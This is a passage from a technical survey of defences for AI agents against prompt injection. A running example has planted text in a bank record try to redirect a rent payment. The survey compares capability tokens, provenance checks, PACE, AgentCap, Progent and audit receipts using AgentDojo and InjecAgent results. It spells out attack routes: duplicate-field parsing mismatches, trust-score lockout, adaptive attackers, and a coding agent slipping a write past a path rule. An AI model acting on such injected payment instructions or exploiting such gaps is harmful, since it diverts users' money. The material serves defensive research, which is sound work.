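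Niyikiza calls the comparison rules the novel part of the design, and their formal verification was still in progress in June 2026. The signatures and expiry checks around them are much better tested.

### Checking a chain back to its root

When the sub-agent requests the rent payment, the bank checks the chain in Niyikiza's format roughly as follows, and refuses the payment if any check fails:

1. A key that the bank trusts signed the first token.
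2. The key that each parent names as its holder signed the next token.
3. Each token's depth is one greater than its parent's and within the maximum that the issuer set.
4. No token expires later than its parent.
5. No token permits more than its parent.
6. Each derived token contains the hash of its parent.
7. The last token permits this call with these arguments.
8. The requester has the private key for the last token.

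The hash in check 6 prevents someone from moving a token to a different parent. The orchestrator might hold one token for the April rent and another for the deposit on a parking space, each permitting a payment of 900 euros to A-100. Without the hash, a token derived for the rent could also pass the other checks under the deposit token, and the record would connect the payment to the wrong task.

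A valid chain shows that no agent widened its authority, but an agent can still choose badly within its authority. If the first token allowed payments to anyone, an orchestrator that had read the planted text could derive a token for paying exactly 900 euros to B-666, and all eight checks would pass. Niyikiza cites such choices as one reason to limit a chain's length. In the rent case, naming the landlord in the first token would help more.

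### Proof of possession and replay

Tokens for agents can pass through a model's context, tool results and messages between agents, where other programs may be able to copy them. Check 8 makes a copy useless without the holder's private key. For each call, the holder uses this key to sign a statement containing the token's identifier, the tool, the argument values, the time and a fresh random identifier. The bank compares the statement with the actual call.

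This *proof of possession* protects against token theft but not against a confused agent. If the software around the model signs every call the model issues, a call to pay B-666 will have a valid proof, so the limit on the payee has to block it.

An attacker could also copy a whole signed request and send it again. Niyikiza recommends accepting statements timestamped within 30 seconds of the checker's clock, in either direction, so a copy could work for about a minute. Repeating a file read is harmless, but for calls with significant side effects, such as paying rent, the checker must store the identifiers of statements it has accepted and reject any repeats.

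If the bank runs two payment servers with separate memories, each could accept the same statement once, and the landlord would be paid twice. To prevent this, the servers can share a memory, or each statement can name the server it is meant for. Neither measure stops the agent from signing a new statement for a second payment, because the new statement has a new identifier. Preventing a second payment this way requires a limit on the number of uses and a checker that keeps count.

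### Revocation and offline checking

Suppose the user discovers the planted text at noon and wants to cancel every token the agent received that morning. A public-key chain lets the bank check tokens offline, using only the issuer's public key, but while offline the bank cannot learn that the user has cancelled a token.

Niyikiza accepts this limitation and leaves the cancellation of individual tokens to other specifications. Short lifetimes limit the harm instead. Someone who steals the key to a 24-hour token can use the token for up to 24 hours, so a token for a single payment should last about as long as the call.

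Coetzee proposes a compromise in which a token can refer to an entry in a signed list of cancelled tokens. The bank keeps a copy of the list and updates it separately, so it doesn't have to contact anyone during a payment. If the list is missing or out of date, the bank refuses the token. Once the list's publisher has recorded a cancellation, the token can keep working for at most:

delay = min(time until the token expires, maximum age of the list)

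If the bank accepts lists up to ten minutes old, the agent might be able to pay B-666 for another ten minutes. A one-minute limit would shorten this, but the bank would then refuse legitimate payments whenever it couldn't get a new list for more than a minute.

A macaroon can instead require a fresh statement from a revocation service for every request. Cancellation then takes effect almost at once, but nobody can pay while that service is down. Without this check, some cancelled tokens keep working for a while. For rent, a short delay in paying is probably better than a payment to a stranger, but an agent that controls machinery over an unreliable connection might need a token that works without the check.

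### Tokens for one exact call

Coetzee also describes a token that can be limited to one exact call. The issuer first grants an agent a root token with broad limits, and agents can pass on narrower versions. The last token in the chain should last only seconds and can contain the hash of a declared action. A bank that enforces this limit refuses tokens without the hash. For the rent, the action might be:

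`{"tool": "send_payment", "params": {"payee": "A-100", "amount": "900.00"}, "target": "bank"}`

The token would then contain:

digest = SHA-256("spt-txn-intent-v1" ‖ 0x00 ‖ canonical form of the action)

The *canonical form* is the agreed way to write the action as bytes. The bank hashes the actual call in the same way and refuses the call if the hashes differ. The bank also records used tokens, so the agent can't make the same payment twice with one token.

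A difference in how the issuer and the bank read an action could let the wrong payment through. Suppose a request contains the payee field twice, first with A-100 and then with B-666. If the issuer's software reads the first value and the bank's reads the second, the bank could pay B-666 using a token issued for A-100. Coetzee ranks such mismatches as the most likely serious risk. The proposal therefore rejects duplicate fields, requires amounts to be strings, and has both sides use the same code.

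An exact token can still permit a harmful action if the issuer approves the wrong declaration. If the planted text has already influenced the model when it declares its action, the declaration will name B-666, and the token will permit exactly that payment. To prevent this, the issuer's policy has to reject the declaration. Coetzee leaves it to that policy to judge whether a declared action is wise.

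### Certificates that a tool change invalidates

A token that names a tool is reliable only if the tool stays the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that has a certificate for writing and testing code and later acquires a web browser from a plugin marketplace. In an ordinary identity system, the certificate remains valid even though the agent can now do much more. Someone could also replace a tool's code without changing its name or version.

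Zhou puts a hash of the complete tool list in the certificate. Each entry contains the tool's identifier, version, code hash and permissions:

H(cert) = SHA-256( canonical list of (identifier, version, code hash, permissions) )

Before each access, the checker recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the result differs from the hash in the certificate, the agent gets no access until a person or organisation authorises the new set of tools. The hash doesn't cover the agent's conversations and memories, so changes to them don't block access.

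For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, which includes the name, version and expected inputs. If a company changed how its payment service worked but kept the description, the certificate would remain valid. The checker also needs a reliable list of the agent's current tools, because compromised agent software could report the old ones. Even harmless updates require a new certificate, which might be tedious for an agent whose tools change every week.

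A basic certificate check takes about 97 microseconds. In tests with 5 to 20 agents and real model calls, Zhou reports that the system added less than 0.02 per cent total overhead and detected all seven attack scenarios without false alarms. The low overhead is plausible because language model calls take far longer than hashes and signatures. The detection result is weaker evidence because the system's designer also chose the scenarios. The hash check wouldn't stop the rent from going to B-666 instead of A-100 either, because both payments use the same tool.

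### Standards work in autumn 2026

Companies that want to accept each other's tokens need a common format. Most work on such a format builds on OAuth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains. The IETF publishes finished specifications as numbered RFCs. An individual Internet-Draft is only a proposal, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it.

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) lets an agent exchange one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token can separately identify the *subject*, on whose behalf the agent acts, and the *actor*, the program that is acting. In the rent example, the subject would be the user and the actor would be the payment agent. The token can also list earlier actors, but Niyikiza notes that this list is only informational for access decisions. The authorisation server has to take part in every delegation,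 and the standard doesn't define limits on argument values.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for agents in which a service replaces the token whenever work passes to another agent. Each new token keeps the subject and actor from the start of the transaction. These two fields record whose transaction it is, but they don't restrict the payee or the amount.

Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396, 2023) give OAuth tokens a structured field for details such as a payee and a maximum amount. Niyikiza uses this field for argument limits. The RFC doesn't define how a holder can derive a narrower token or a checker can verify a chain of such tokens. DPoP (RFC 9449, 2023) adds proof of possession to an existing token and leaves its permissions unchanged.

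MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, builds its authorisation on OAuth. An ordinary OAuth scope can limit a token to certain services, but Niyikiza points out that it doesn't specify which argument values an agent should use for a task. MCP has also adopted Cross App Access as an official extension. According to SC Media, a security news outlet, Cross App Access routes connections between agents and applications through a company's identity provider, the service that manages its logins, so administrators can see and control which agents connect to which applications. Without it, an application may give an agent a token that never appears in the company's central logs.

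Cross App Access also lets an agent request a short-lived token with less access, such as read-only access. The token limits the kind of access but not the argument values, so a token with permission to pay would not restrict who gets paid. The application decides how long the token lasts, and the identity provider can't shorten it. SC Media reports 25 early adopters, but its account comes mainly from Okta, one of the companies behind the protocol.

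The OAuth working group held online meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that discussing a proposal doesn't make it a standard. The 14 September meeting covered another way to prove possession of a key, by signing web requests. This would make stolen tokens harder to use, but it wouldn't limit the argument values they permit.

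| Work | Status in early October 2026 | Limits argument values? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token Exchange | RFC, 2020 | No |
| Rich Authorization Requests | RFC, 2023 | Can, if the issuer includes them |
| DPoP | RFC, 2023 | No |
| MCP authorisation with ordinary OAuth scopes | In use | No |
| Cross App Access | Official MCP extension with early adopters | No, only the kind of access |
| Niyikiza | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 | Can, with ranges and lists, if the issuer includes them |
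| Coetzee | Individual draft, expires 20 January 2027 | Can, to exact values, if the token includes the action's hash |
| Signatures on web requests | Proposal under discussion | No |

Both drafts that can limit argument values are still changing. Niyikiza removed several types of limit between March and June. Coetzee's July revision corrected two substantive errors, one of which was mistaking a general OAuth security guide for the transaction token specification.

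A bank could still use the published RFCs to issue a useful token for paying rent. Rich Authorization Requests could specify the payee and amount, DPoP could bind the token to the agent's key, and Token Exchange could produce a narrower token for a sub-agent. The bank and the agent's developer would have to agree on what the payee and amount fields mean, and the agent would have to contact the authorisation server each time it delegated a task.

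## How well do provenance checks and capability tokens work together?

A capability token that leaves the payee blank allows payment to either A-100 or B-666. A provenance check can distinguish the two by where each identifier came from, but coming from a trusted source doesn't authorize a payment.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes software for running agents that treats these as two separate questions. A call that sends data to an outside service has to pass both checks:

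allow(call) = permission(call) ∧ flow(call)

The permission check requires, among other things, a capability for the resource, room in the agent's budget, and approval by a fixed rule or a person. The flow check requires that the recipient may receive the data and that the data is trustworthy enough for the operation. An operation must meet every requirement of both checks. For example, a user's approval doesn't replace a missing capability, and permission to release private data doesn't make a stranger's text trustworthy.

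### How AgentCap issues a token

AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, runs a provenance check before it issues a token. The agent proposes a call and declares an intent, such as "pay bill". A policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a token, and a gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call to the tool. The token has 13 fields:

τ = ⟨j, u, a, r, i, s, θ, q, e, b, P, G, ρ⟩

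| Fields | Meaning | In the rent example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| j, ρ | Token identifier and reference to the audit record | Token 5512, decision 88 |
| u, s | Agent and session | Payment agent, this morning's session |
| a, r | Action and resource | Write, bank transfers |
| i | Declared intent | Pay bill |
| θ | Agent's trust score when the engine issued the token | 0.8 |
| q, e | Time of issue and expiry | Expires after 30 seconds |
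| b | Number of calls allowed | 1 |
| P | Other permissions the agent needs first | Read the balance |
| G | Groups used to forbid combinations | Financial writes |

None of these fields contains the payee. The engine checks the payee when it issues the token, but the gateway compares only the action and resource with the token. If something changed the payee from A-100 to B-666 between the two checks, the token would still match the call. AgentCap relies on trusted wrapper software to prevent this. Coetzee's token, which contains a hash of the exact call, would expose the change.

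The engine issues a token only if all seven conditions hold:

1. The engine has not sandboxed the agent, which would remove all its permissions.
2. The policy's catalogue contains the requested capability.
3. Each protected argument has acceptable provenance.
4. The policy permits the declared intent for this capability.
5. The agent's trust score is high enough.
6. The agent holds valid tokens for all prerequisites in the same session.
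7. The new token would not create a forbidden combination with others the agent holds in that session.

The intent condition is weak on its own because the model supplies the intent. An agent under an attacker's influence can declare "pay bill" for a payment to B-666. The declaration only prevents the agent from later using that token for an unrelated purpose.

Under some settings, the trust score could let an attacker who can't redirect the rent stop the agent from paying it. The score starts at 0.8 by default. Each refused call multiplies it by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes one per cent of the gap to 1. The example policy for sending money requires a score of at least 0.8. If the agent tries to pay B-666 and the engine refuses, the score falls to 0.56, and the agent needs 79 normal outcomes before it can get a token to pay A-100. An operator could avoid this by setting a lower threshold.

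### Support in trusted context

For the third condition, the policy author labels sources as trusted or untrusted. The user's request and selected fields that the application controls are trusted, and free text from tools is untrusted. The policy author also lists the arguments to protect. As the agent runs, AgentCap records which values each source supplied. It rejects a protected argument if only untrusted sources supplied its value.

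In April, the request contains A-100. The bank records also contain A-100, from the March payment, and B-666, in the reference text. If the model outputs A-100, the argument passes because the number is in the trusted request. If the model outputs B-666, the engine issues no token because the number appears only in the untrusted reference field.

FIDES would have to hide the reference text from the model to allow the rent payment. AgentCap allows the payment even after the model reads the text, so it interferes less with legitimate work.

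The provenance check shows only that a trusted source contains the value, not why the model chose it. If the user's request named both the landlord and the electricity company, planted text could get the rent paid to the electricity company, since both account numbers appear in trusted sources. The check also skips arguments outside the protected list. The example policy protects only the recipient, so a landlord could write "rent is now 9,000 euros" in a reference field and possibly get paid that amount.

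### Delegation and forbidden combinations

An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session if the policy allows delegation between their types. With primes marking the child's fields and d the number of further delegations allowed, the rule is:

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

A child token can allow fewer calls and less time than its parent, but it covers the same action and resource. A supervising agent therefore can't narrow a payment token to one payee, as it could with a macaroon, so the payee's provenance still needs to be checked when the worker pays. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave provenance tracking across contexts to future work. If a supervisor copied B-666 into an ordinary message to the worker, the number might lose its untrusted mark, as happened with the separate CaMeL agents.

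A policy can also forbid an agent from holding two permissions in the same session. Reading customer records and sending email can each be harmless, for example, but an agent that does both can leak the records. A separate analyser checks every pair of capabilities before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it checked 28 pairs, six of which the policy prohibited. The analysis also showed that no agent could delete a customer, because deletion required another permission that the policy prohibited in combination with it.

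The researchers don't say whether an expired token still counts as held. If it doesn't, an agent could use one token to read the records, wait for it to expire, and then request an email token while the records are still in its context.

### AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap with two models on AgentDojo's 949 attacked cases and InjecAgent's 1,054:

| Test and model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, AgentCap | Utility lost without attacks |
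| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% | 5.9 points |

Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences in utility could be due to chance. InjecAgent has no clean cases of its own, and the researchers made only 51. On those cases, the losses of 11.7 and 5.9 points amount to six and three tasks.

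The researchers wrote the policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, then froze the policies before the tests. The policies don't check for particular attack texts. This makes the test fairer than the FIDES tests, which labelled exactly the fields that the attacks use. Still, the researchers had a list of every task the agent would receive, which a company deploying an agent wouldn't have.

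The attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o fall into three groups:

- Some only aimed to make the agent write a particular text to the user, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.
- Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect.
- In the remaining attacks, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

The last two groups are gaps in the policies. The researchers had frozen the policies, so the same gaps were presumably present when they tested GPT-5.4. The zeros for that model may therefore partly reflect its resistance to these particular attacks, and a different attack might succeed.

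AgentCap takes a median of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 79.9 to verify one. A three-level chain takes 151.4 microseconds. Meeting the prerequisites could take much longer. For example, if the agent must read the balance before paying, it may need an extra model call, which these measurements don't include.

### Comparison with Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the handwritten policy. A language model reads the user's task, writes rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use, and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence these proposals, so an SMT solver (a program that decides logical questions about formulas) compares the old and new rules. If the new rules permit only calls that the old ones already permitted, Progent applies them automatically. Otherwise it requires approval. Replacing payee A-100 with B-666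 would need approval because it permits a new call, even though the number of permitted payees stays the same.

In their own tests, Shi and colleagues used Progent to reduce attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. Only 6 per cent of policy updates needed approval. Operators can set Progent to deny these updates, refer them to a person or approve them, so the results depend on this setting.

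Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent's released code on the same 949 cases as AgentCap. With GPT-4o and no attacks, Progent completed 68.04 per cent of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.35 per cent. Under attack, the figures were 59.64 and 74.88 per cent. They also report a lower attack success rate for AgentCap. They attribute the difference in task completion to the way Progent restricts arguments to values that the model predicts from the task, which blocks legitimate values it didn't predict. AgentCap accepts any value with trusted support, but it also had an advantage because its policies were written by people who had read the tasks.

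### Could a review replace the run-time check?

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that some kinds of review before a tool or plugin is deployed can't justify removing the check on each call. Its example is an email skill, a package of instructions and code that an agent can use. The code sends whatever email body the model writes. Two versions of the skill have identical code and interfaces, but one version's instructions tell the model to use a fixed template, while the other's tell it to copy a password from its context into the email.

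To define a leak, let O(K, s) be the probability distribution of what skill K sends when the secret is s. K is safe to exempt from checking if, for any two secrets and in every context that an attacker might set up:

d(O(K, s₀), O(K, s₁)) ≤ δ

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and δ is the most the operator will tolerate. So changing the secret must hardly change what an observer sees.

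Now suppose a review gives the same verdict J on a safe skill and a leaking one:

J(K_safe) = J(K_leak)

A rule based only on that verdict must treat both skills alike, so if it never exempts a leaking skill from checking, it must also keep checking the safe one.

The theorem applies only to reviews that give the two skills the same verdict, so it doesn't show that all review is pointless. In the email example, a review of the code alone would give both skills the same verdict. So would a text scanner, if rewording the malicious instructions could get them past it.

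### Matching values and cutting paths

Just before each call runs, PACE freezes the call's arguments and looks for their values among the recorded ones. If an argument matches a recorded value, PACE links it to that value's history. Otherwise, PACE records the argument as a new value without a history. In April, PACE would link B-666 to the bank's untrusted reference text.

To find secrets that an agent has disguised, PACE also searches for encoded copies:

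match(y, x) = 1 exactly when some known encoding of x occurs in y

The encodings include changes in case and spacing, base64, hexadecimal and common hashes. The search misses paraphrases, translations and secrets split into pieces. Short secrets can also cause false matches. For example, a PIN of 1900 would match a payment of 1,900 euros.

PACE then looks for recorded paths from untrusted or protected values to an unsafe effect. For B-666, the path goes from the reference text to the recipient argument, then to the payment call, and ends with the transfer. PACE has to cut every such path at the lowest cost, using costs that the operator has set. It can't change earlier calls, so the choice comes down to:

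cost of cut = min{cost of blocking the call, cost of cutting all argument links on such paths}

Cutting an argument link means removing the value without revealing anything about it. The operator must also guarantee that the model would have made the call regardless of that value. Operators can rarely guarantee this for a call that a model chose, so PACE usually blocks the call.

### Checking effects against the request

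PACE's second check is whether the user has permitted the call. Fixed software, without a language model, turns the user's authenticated request into a capability with limits such as purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry. For example, "Pay 900 euros to A-100" becomes permission for that transfer. PACE then lists the concrete effects of the proposed call and checks nine conditions, including whether the permission covers each effect and whether enough of the budget remains. A payment to B-666 fails because the request doesn't authorise it.

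In the tested version, this capability is a record inside the checking software, not a token the agent presents. Li and colleagues also specify signed, single-use tokens for systems spread over several computers, but didn't test them.

### The guarantee and the tested version

Li and colleagues describe two configurations, of which PACE-C has the stronger guarantee. It never undoes a cut, and it rechecks the final call's effects after any change. If the operator's labels are right and PACE has recorded every step, no recorded path from an untrusted or protected value can reach an unsafe effect.

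All the experiments used PACE-P, which is more permissive in three ways. It can restore a call when the path check blocks it but the effect check accepts it. It can apply the operator's predefined repairs without rechecking the repaired call. It can also allow low-impact calls even when they lack authority or exceed the budget.

Suppose the user says "email Carla the reference text from my last bank transaction". The path check would block the email because the reference text is untrusted. PACE-C would leave it blocked, but PACE-P could restore it because the user asked for it. PACE-P keeps a narrower guarantee that an unauthorised effect that is irreversible or sends data outside can occur only through one of the predefined repairs. This guarantee also assumes correct labels and a correct reading of the request.

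The path guarantee therefore belongs to a configuration whose usefulness nobody has measured. The ablation described below suggests that it might be low.

### PACE on eight benchmarks

Li and colleagues tested PACE-P with gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-27B on eight benchmarks. They compared its attack success rate with those of competing defences in 79 combinations of model and attack group. PACE-P had the lowest rate in 62 and tied for the lowest in 14. In the other three, agents using the defences with lower rates completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

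On the full benchmarks, PACE-P lost at most 2.92 percentage points of utility compared with no defence. The table gives the AgentDojo results for whichever of three attack types worked best against each system:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, PACE-P | Utility, no defence | Utility, PACE-P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% | 3.02% | 0.0% | 62.59% | 59.67% |
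| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.84% | 61.53% | 5.09% | 75.68% | 75.25% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% | 69.00% | 8.11% | 73.77% | 72.05% |

Progent's 69 per cent is far above the 1.0 per cent that its developers reported. The two evaluations used different models and attacks, and may have used different approval settings. The undefended rate of 100 per cent is also far above the 33.23 per cent that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured for GPT-5.4.

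The comparison tables also seem to contain a copying error. Five consecutive figures for CaMeL on one benchmark (71.75, 13.00, 88.50, 99.00 and 28.57) are identical to those for a different defence on another. PACE-P had an attack success rate of zero in the affected columns and already tied with other defences there. The error therefore doesn't change the count of 62, but it is still a reason to check the other comparison figures against the raw records.

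Li and colleagues don't report how much time PACE adds. AgentCap's timings, which are in microseconds, can't be used to estimate this because PACE also builds and searches a graph.

### The ablation

Li and colleagues also tested Qwen with eight versions of PACE, each with different parts switched on. Each version ran once on the same 1,167 cases, so differences between versions aren't due to easier tasks. Besides AgentDojo, the table covers AgentDyn, which simulates tasks such as shopping, and PASB, which includes attacks on an agent's memory.

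| Version | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attacks | AgentDyn utility | PASB attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% | 41.4% |
| Path check only | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.0% |
| Effect check only | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Both checks | 0.0% | 65.2% | 1.7% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Complete PACE-P | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% |

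The path check alone stopped the AgentDojo and AgentDyn attacks by blocking nearly everything. The effect check did almost as well on security and allowed much more legitimate work. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in one of 60 cases (1.7 per cent) with the effect check and in none with the path check.

The complete version of PACE includes a third component that adjusts how it handles a call at the tool boundary. It mainly reduces refusals. On MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, adding this component to the effect check reduced refusals from 99.3 to 1.6 per cent.

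These results are weak evidence that provenance adds security once a system checks permission carefully. Li and colleagues found no security benefit unique to the full combination. However, the effect check also uses some provenance records, so the experiment doesn't cleanly separate provenance from permission checking. A path check might matter more where permissions are broad and don't specify values such as the payee.

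The AgentDyn figures also suggest that the utility loss may not always be small. Complete PACE-P reduced the number of completed tasks from 40 of 60 to 20 of 60, whereas utility with the same model fell only from 63.39 to 60.54 per cent on the full benchmark. Both results could be right because the mix of tasks differs, so the loss depends on what users ask for.

### An attacker that adapts

A fixed set of attacks can miss weaknesses that a persistent attacker would find. Li and colleagues therefore gave an attacking model up to 50 attempts at each of 30 AgentDojo cases. After each round, the model received feedback that included the agent's tool calls and PACE's decisions, and wrote four new attacks. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE-P. With only 30 cases, the true success rate against PACE-P could still be as high as 11.4 per cent (the upper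 limit of the researchers' 95 per cent interval).

In 16 of the 30 cases, the agent never attempted the attacker's call, so PACE-P had nothing to block. Across the other 14, PACE-P blocked all 157 of the agent's attempts. The attacker used the same Qwen model as the agent, and a stronger attacker might do better.

The researchers also chose only attacks whose calls the user's request didn't authorise. They left out banking, where the problem in the rent example is most serious. In an audit of AgentDojo's 629 original cases, the authority check rejected the attacker's call in only 60 of the 144 banking cases. Another part of PACE would have to stop the call in the other 84.

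### Paying an attached invoice

Suppose the user writes "pay the attached invoice", and the plumber's invoice gives account E-500. The request authorises a payment but doesn't contain the account number. AgentCap would refuse the payment if E-500 appeared only in the untrusted attachment. A forged invoice with account B-666 would have the same kind of provenance, so the records can't show which invoice is genuine.

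How well the two work together in PACE depends on how the software turns the request into a permission. If the permission doesn't specify the payee, the effect check might accept B-666 as readily as E-500. The path check would block both, but PACE-P could then restore either payment.

**Refusing** prevents the agent from paying a forged invoice, but also stops it from doing what the user asked. The user may then pay the invoice themselves by copying its account number into the bank's website. If the invoice is forged, the money still goes to the attacker, so refusing protects the user only if it leads them to check the number.

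**Asking the user** lets the agent pay a genuine invoice from a new supplier. Shi and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user tells an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. At first, Progent's policy only permits finding that email. The tasks include sending a summary on Slack, so the agent needs more permissions. Later, the agent reads another email with planted instructions to forward the inbox to an attacker. The solver can detect that both requests would expand the policy, but it can't determine which one the user wants.

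A person has to make that judgement. Even if the confirmation message gives the origin of the account number, the user may have nothing to compare the number with. Phoning the plumber helps if the user got the phone number from somewhere other than the invoice. Li and colleagues don't count user confirmation as cutting a path, because the tool call can still do the same thing after the user confirms it.

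If the user approves a payment from an invoice, the system should permit only that payment rather than mark the whole invoice as trusted. Zhang grants such permissions with a single-use capability.

**A verified payee list** gives the agent a trusted account number to compare with the invoice. Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate's approved list with two models that received messages imitating a common business email fraud. Both models attempted the unauthorised payment in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. AgentCap could also use such a list if the policy marked it as trusted context. E-500 would then have trusted support even though the model read it in the invoice.

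The list should also record who owns each account. A program could then use the invoice only to identify the supplier and take the account number from the list. A forged invoice could still make the agent overpay a real supplier or pay for work that was never done. Limiting the amount reduces that loss, and requiring the invoice to match an order the user placed would be better still.

| Invoice | Refuse | Ask the user | Use a payee list |
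| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine, from a known supplier | Not paid | Paid if the user agrees | Paid |
| Genuine, from a new supplier | Not paid | Paid if the user agrees | Not paid until someone adds the supplier |
| Forged, with the attacker's account | Not paid | Paid if the user is fooled | Not paid |
| From a known supplier, but too high | Not paid | Paid if the user misses the error | Paid if within the limit |

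For a company that pays the same suppliers every month, the list is probably the best default, with a human check for new suppliers. But an attacker can still claim that an existing supplier has changed its bank account, so whoever updates the list has to confirm the change with the supplier, using contact details that didn't come from the message announcing it.

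## Can an auditor verify an authorisation decision afterwards?

Suppose the user complains in October that the April rent went to B-666. The operator produces a signed record according to which its monitor approved a payment of 900 euros to A-100. An auditor has to decide how strong the record is as evidence.

### What a signature on a record proves

Like any signature, this one shows only whose key signed the text, and the text could still be false. The monitor might have approved B-666, or the operator might have written the record last week and given it an April date. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), storing a record's hash with an outsider can prove that the record existed and hasn't changed, but not who wrote it, whether anyone authorised the action, or whether the content is true.

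Even to establish a record's origin, the auditor has to get the operator's public key from outside the record, because a forger could sign a false record with a new key and attach the matching public key.

### What a receipt has to bind

A receipt is a signed record of an authorisation decision or an action, made for someone to check later. It *binds* a detail if nobody can change that detail without invalidating the signature. Linfeng Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, describes a receipt system for coding agents that binds these details:

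| Detail | What could go wrong without it |
| --- | --- |
| The complete action, with all arguments | A receipt for "send payment" could fit any payee |
| The policy in force at the time | The operator could present a stricter policy written in May |
| The decision, and whether it came before or after the run | A refusal could pass as a permission |
| The position in the log | The auditor couldn't tell which log entry the receipt belongs to |
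| The signer | The auditor wouldn't know whose key to use |

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, also requires a record of the outcome and the session context, such as the user's request and the data the agent has read. The session context could include a link to the provenance graph.

The monitor also has to store the record before it gives permission. If it gave permission first and the disk was full, the payment would go out and leave no record. An attacker might fill the disk on purpose. If the monitor stores the record first, a crash can at worst leave a record of permission for a payment that never happened, and the auditor can check that with the bank.

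*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker that runs operations for coding agents and writes two records for each operation. If it can't write the first record, it doesn't run the operation. If it can't write the second, which contains the result, it reports the failure but can't undo the operation. The broker also records the requests it refuses.

### CATP from the hook to the offline check

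CATP works with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both have a *hook*, a point at which they run an outside program before a tool call and wait for its answer. The process has seven steps:

1. The agent software sends the proposed call to the hook. An adapter converts the call to a common format, which Zhou calls the normalised action.
2. CATP loads the policy and goes through its rules in order. The first rule that matches determines the decision.
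3. CATP hashes the policy and the normalised action.
4. It writes the complete action to a file, adds an entry to a hash-chained log, and waits until both are on the disk.
5. Only then does it return "allow" or "deny".
6. When someone later requests a receipt, CATP exports that day's log up to the chosen entry, together with the complete action. It copies the entry's details into a receipt and signs it.
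7. The auditor checks the signature, the export, the chain, the entry and the action without contacting the operator. An auditor who has the policy can also check its hash.

In step 6, CATP copies the policy's hash from the log entry. If it hashed the current policy file instead, a receipt for an April decision could contain the hash of the October policy.

The hash of an action is:

SHA-256("catp:action:v1" ‖ newline ‖ canonical form of the action)

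The input to a policy's hash starts with different text, so nobody can pass off one kind of hash as the other. Each log entry's hash covers both hashes, the decision, the time, the matched rule and the previous entry's hash.

On an Intel Mac, the hook took about 143 milliseconds per call without a policy, mostly to start the program, and enforcing a policy added a median of about 85 milliseconds. Issuing a receipt took about 184 milliseconds and verifying one about 174. These delays would hardly slow an agent that waits seconds for its model, but CATP could process only about four calls a second in this test.

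Zhou also tested whether the two agents obey the hook. A fixed program replaced the model and requested a shell command or a file edit, which the policy either allowed or denied. The agents obeyed the hook in all eight combinations of agent, action and decision, and the denied actions left no file behind. In another test, a logging program held back the hook's output until the hook had finished, and Codex missed the denial. A small change to the surrounding software can therefore let an action run even though its refusal was recorded.

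A valid CATP receipt can also record a permission that nobody intended. CATP allows tools that no rule mentions, whereas ScopeGate refuses them. In one test, a rule against writing to a folder named "secrets" stopped Claude Code but not Codex. Codex puts the file's path inside a block of text that the rule doesn't examine, and a receipt for its edit would pass every check.

### Valid signatures on contradictory receipts

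A receipt repeats details from the log entry, so the two copies can disagree. Zhou used a temporary key to sign 13 test receipts, of which one was correct and 12 had faults in the receipt or its evidence. The verifier judged eight correctly but wrongly accepted the other five, whose decision, tool, reason, matched rule or time differed from the log entry. A receipt could contain "allow" while the entry contained "deny", and the signature and all the hashes were still correct.

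The verifier had never compared these five fields. After Zhou added the comparisons, the verifier gave the right answer for all 13 receipts. Zhou chose the cases, so other comparisons might still be missing.

An outsider couldn't have made these receipts without the signing key, but the operator under audit has that key. A bug in an honest operator's software could cause the same contradictions.

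Even when all the fields agree, the decision may not follow from the policy. CATP's verifier can confirm which policy the monitor used, but the auditor would have to run that policy again to find out whether it allows the payment. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a separate program that recomputes each decision from the receipts, the original authorisation, the starting state and the definitions of the operations. The program doesn't use any of the monitor's checking code, so a bug in that code won't automatically reappear in the audit.

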